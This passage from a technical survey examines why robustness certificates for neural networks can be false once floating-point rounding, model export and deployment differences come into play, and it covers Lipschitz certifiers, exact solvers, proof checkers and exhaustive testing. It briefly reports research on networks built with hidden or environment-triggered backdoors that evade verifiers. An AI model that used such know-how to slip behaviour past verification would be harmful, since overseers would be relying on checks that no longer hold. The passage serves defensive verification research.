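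The worked example shows a milder effect without any large numbers. At x = −0.99999994, the real margin is about 0.00000003. In float32, the program rounds x + 2 to 1 and −0.5x + 2 to 2.5, so it computes a margin of exactly 0. Certifying every radius below 1, which is correct for the network in real arithmetic, is therefore slightly wrong for this program.

### The verifier's arithmetic and the deployed model

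*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) distinguishes rounding in the certifier's calculation from rounding in the network's execution. Rounding in the certifier can make the certificate false even for the network computed in exact real arithmetic. Computing with exact fractions prevents this, as does directed rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

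Neither remedy accounts for rounding in the deployed network. For the sum above, directed rounding in float64 gives the interval [1, 1], which is correct in exact arithmetic but does not contain the −2 that the float32 program returns.

The deployed model can also differ from the verified one for reasons unrelated to rounding. Verifiers usually analyse an exported copy of a network, and *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes how export can change what the network computes. The copy may omit a branch that the program did not take during export, or treat the edges of an image differently. A valid certificate for the copy may therefore not apply to the network in use.

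### False certificates from 2020 to 2025

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, cite earlier reports that Reluplex and MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, occasionally gave wrong results. To search for such failures systematically, they ran MIPVerify on small convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and checked its certificates against five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch. With 32 images per dataset, this made 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found a brightness-adjusted image that MIPVerify certified and another image inside the certified ball that PyTorch classified differently. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less accurate than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82. Whether a certificate was false could therefore depend on which library routine ran the network.

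Murray describes two later results. Zombori and colleagues built networks with hidden trigger inputs that a complete verifier failed to detect. Jin and colleagues showed in 2024 that rounding inside a certifier can inflate the certified radius, and found adversarial examples within the inflated radius.

In 2025, Szász and colleagues constructed networks with a backdoor triggered by the computing environment, such as the order of additions or the precision, rather than by a special input. These networks behave differently on the deployed machine than under the arithmetic that the verifier assumes. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. They conclude that theoretical soundness (correct bounds on the real-valued output) does not imply practical soundness (correct bounds on what the deployed program computes). The result shows that these verifiers cannot guarantee practical soundness,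 but it does not show how often ordinary networks fail, because these networks were built to fail.

### Why exact solvers are more exposed

On ordinary networks, exact solvers are more vulnerable to rounding errors than fast bounds. An exact solver certifies balls that reach almost to the decision boundary, where a tiny error can change the decision. A loose bound usually certifies only balls that stop well short of it. Jia and Rinard ran CROWN and MIPVerify on the same 32 MNIST images and on versions they had darkened until the images were barely robust. MIPVerify certified every image in both sets, while CROWN certified 29 of the originals and none of the darkened versions.

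In the worked example, the Lipschitz certificate extends only to radius 0.5, where the margin is still at least 0.25. CROWN happens to reach the exact radius on this network, so it is as exposed to rounding error as an exact solver. Protection from rounding error therefore comes from slack in the bound, not from the type of method. Branch and bound is designed to remove that slack, so a complete verifier built on fast bounds should be about as exposed as other exact methods. According to Murray, alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and CORA all assume real arithmetic, both for the network and for their own calculations.

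Slack offers little protection if an attacker supplies the network. Jia and Rinard built a network for which CROWN's certificate was false under all five PyTorch implementations.

### A formally verified certifier

Ordinary programming errors can also produce false certificates. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in a published certifier by Leino and colleagues that uses global Lipschitz constants. One flaw made the constant too small for layers with very small weights. When the certifier was run on a network altered to expose this flaw, it certified 98.42 percent of MNIST test images as correctly classified and robust to l2 changes of up to 1.58. Attacks succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 images despite their certificates.

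Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. Their program applies the Lipschitz certificate to each margin, using the product of the layers' l2 norms as the constant. It computes with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic cannot invalidate the result.

Power iteration, the usual way to compute a matrix's l2 norm, approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives a value too small to be a safe bound. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It replaces the matrix M by MᵀM k times, takes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), and then takes k square roots. The result is never below the l2 norm of the original matrix, because each replacement squares the l2 norm and the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the l2 norm. For the matrix with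 rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose l2 norm is about 1.414, the bounds are 2, 1.68, 1.54 and 1.48 after zero to three replacements.

The table gives the results for networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants.

| Dataset | l2 radius | Time to compute the constants | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 17 minutes | 98.4% | 95.40% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 20 minutes | 89.1% | 79.54% |
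| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 19 hours | 57.7% | 35.95% |

The program computes the constants once per network, then takes about 8 milliseconds per output. Certified accuracy was at most 0.22 percentage points lower than with the unverified certifier. The restriction to simple networks reduced accuracy more. The program accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, while unverified methods have certified 78.1 percent of CIFAR-10 images at the same radius on more advanced networks.

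Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that their proof treats the network itself as computing with real numbers. Murray tested whether this assumption matters. A search over 8-bit images found no false certificates for the three networks in the table at the stated radii. False certificates existed for other inputs, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. Murray then altered the networks to amplify rounding errors, which lowered their accuracy by less than two percentage points. The search now refuted 24 certificates on MNIST, 204 on Fashion-MNIST and 370 (7.9 percent) on CIFAR-10. A formally verified certifier can therefore issue false certificates at ordinary radii when someone else controls the weights.

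### Allowing for rounding in the bound

A simple precaution is to verify a slightly larger ball than the one claimed, such as a radius of 0.1 for a claim of 0.0999. Jia and Rinard reject this as a guarantee because the rounding error could exceed the chosen margin. A sound method has to compute a bound on the rounding error for each network.

A larger Lipschitz constant does not help either. Rounding can move the output by a fixed step however close two inputs are, so the floating-point network has no Lipschitz constant. Murray keeps the real-number constant L and adds two error bounds, E0 for the margin at x0 and Ee for margins anywhere in the ball of radius e. The certificate requires

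computed margin at x0 − L · e − E0 − Ee > 0

In the worked example, if both error bounds were 0.01, the certified radius would fall from 0.5 to 0.48. Murray computes the error bounds layer by layer:

1. Bound the length of the vector that enters the layer, for every input in the ball.
2. Check that no number can exceed the largest value the format can store.
3. Multiply the error from earlier layers by roughly the layer's l2 norm.
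4. Add the layer's own rounding error. This is roughly the number of inputs to the layer, times the format's relative rounding error, times the l2 norm of the matrix of absolute weights, times the length from step 1.

For 3,072 inputs, the product of the first two factors in step 4 is about 0.0002 in float32 but 1.5 in float16, where the bounds become useless. Murray's certifier certifies no images in float16, and in float64 it certifies the same images as in real arithmetic.

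The next table gives certified accuracy in percent for float32 networks. GPUPoly is an earlier tool that propagates linear bounds and accounts for rounding at each step of its analysis.

| Dataset | Lipschitz, real arithmetic | Lipschitz, float32 | Lipschitz, float32 with measurements | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 90.46 |
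| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST (47 characters) | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.00 |

The measurements come from also running the network in float64, which gives the actual sizes of the rounding error and the intermediate values at x0. With these measurements, Murray's method loses few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where the inputs have large norms compared with the certified radius. GPUPoly loses nearly all its certificates on three of the four datasets because its rounding allowances accumulate through every product in the analysis. All the networks were trained for small global Lipschitz constants, which favours the Lipschitz method, but GPUPoly had the easier task of certifying only an l-infinity ball inside the l2 ball.

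Murray also replaced most of the exact fractions in Gram iteration with float64 arithmetic and a proven error limit, which cut the time to compute the CIFAR-10 constants from 19 hours to 20 seconds. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory, but the theory does not cover merged operations or specialised accelerators, and the Python program that applies it is unverified.

General program verifiers, which model every rounding step, can instead be used to verify the network's C code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results on 912 queries. Without added models of the mathematics library, ESBMC answered 162 correctly and none incorrectly, but ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC answered 371 correctly and 121 incorrectly.

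### Proofs that a small program can check

An exact solver is a large program that usually computes in floating point. One can have it produce a proof that a much smaller program checks, instead of verifying the solver itself. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) bases such proofs on Farkas' lemma. A set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when one can multiply them by nonnegative numbers and add them to get a contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1, and these multipliers are the certificate.

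For the worked example with radius 0.9, suppose that some input in the ball has a margin of 0 or less. The proof needs one certificate for each state of b2:

- If b2 is off, the margin is 0.5 + 0.5x, so 0.5x ≤ −0.5. The ball requires −x ≤ 0.9. Twice the first inequality plus the second gives 0 ≤ −0.1.
- If b2 is on, the margin is 0.5 + x, so x ≤ −0.5. The neuron's state requires −0.5x ≤ 0. The first inequality plus twice the second gives 0 ≤ −0.5.

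A complete proof must also show that a1, a2 and b1 are always on, which follows from similar combinations of inequalities. The checker only multiplies and adds fractions, so a proof it accepts is valid regardless of how the solver found the multipliers or whether the solver rounded. If rounding makes the multipliers slightly wrong, the checker rejects them, and a true result may remain unproved until the solver supplies better ones.

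Gokavarapu proves that each contradiction needs at most one more inequality than there are variables, which keeps individual certificates short. The whole proof can still be very long, because branch and bound needs a certificate for every case it closes.

The checker can itself be formally verified. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) presents a checker written in the language of the theorem prover Imandra. This checker computes with arbitrary precision and is slower than an unverified C++ version. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) proves that if the checker accepts a certificate, the verification query has no solution.

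These certificates remove the need to trust the solver, but they still describe the network in real-number arithmetic, not the program that runs. George and colleagues try to narrow this gap with a framework in the proof assistant Lean. It uses one definition of a network for both running and verifying it, can interpret that definition in real or float32 arithmetic, and checks CROWN-style certificates from outside tools. Its fast GPU routines are unverified, so a proof about the definition applies to the running program only if those routines compute what the definition specifies.

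### Testing every input on the deployed device

If the network rounds its inputs to a small grid, as in the enumeration method of the previous section, a developer can run every possible input on the deployed system. Jia and Rinard point out that floating-point error then cannot invalidate the result. The check uses the outputs the device produces, so it needs no model of how the device rounds numbers or orders additions.

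The result holds only for the implementation that the developer ran. A different processor or a new library version requires another run. Even the number of inputs processed at once can matter, because the library may select a different routine. Jia and Rinard timed their check on a workstation that evaluated many states together, while an aircraft controller might handle one at a time on another chip.

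Enumeration also assumes that the same input always gives the same output. If scheduling can change the order of additions, one run per input is not enough. Libraries with reproducible operations solve this, but *TAO* notes that they reduce performance and take considerable engineering work. Integer arithmetic also avoids the problem, because the order of additions does not affect an integer sum unless it overflows.
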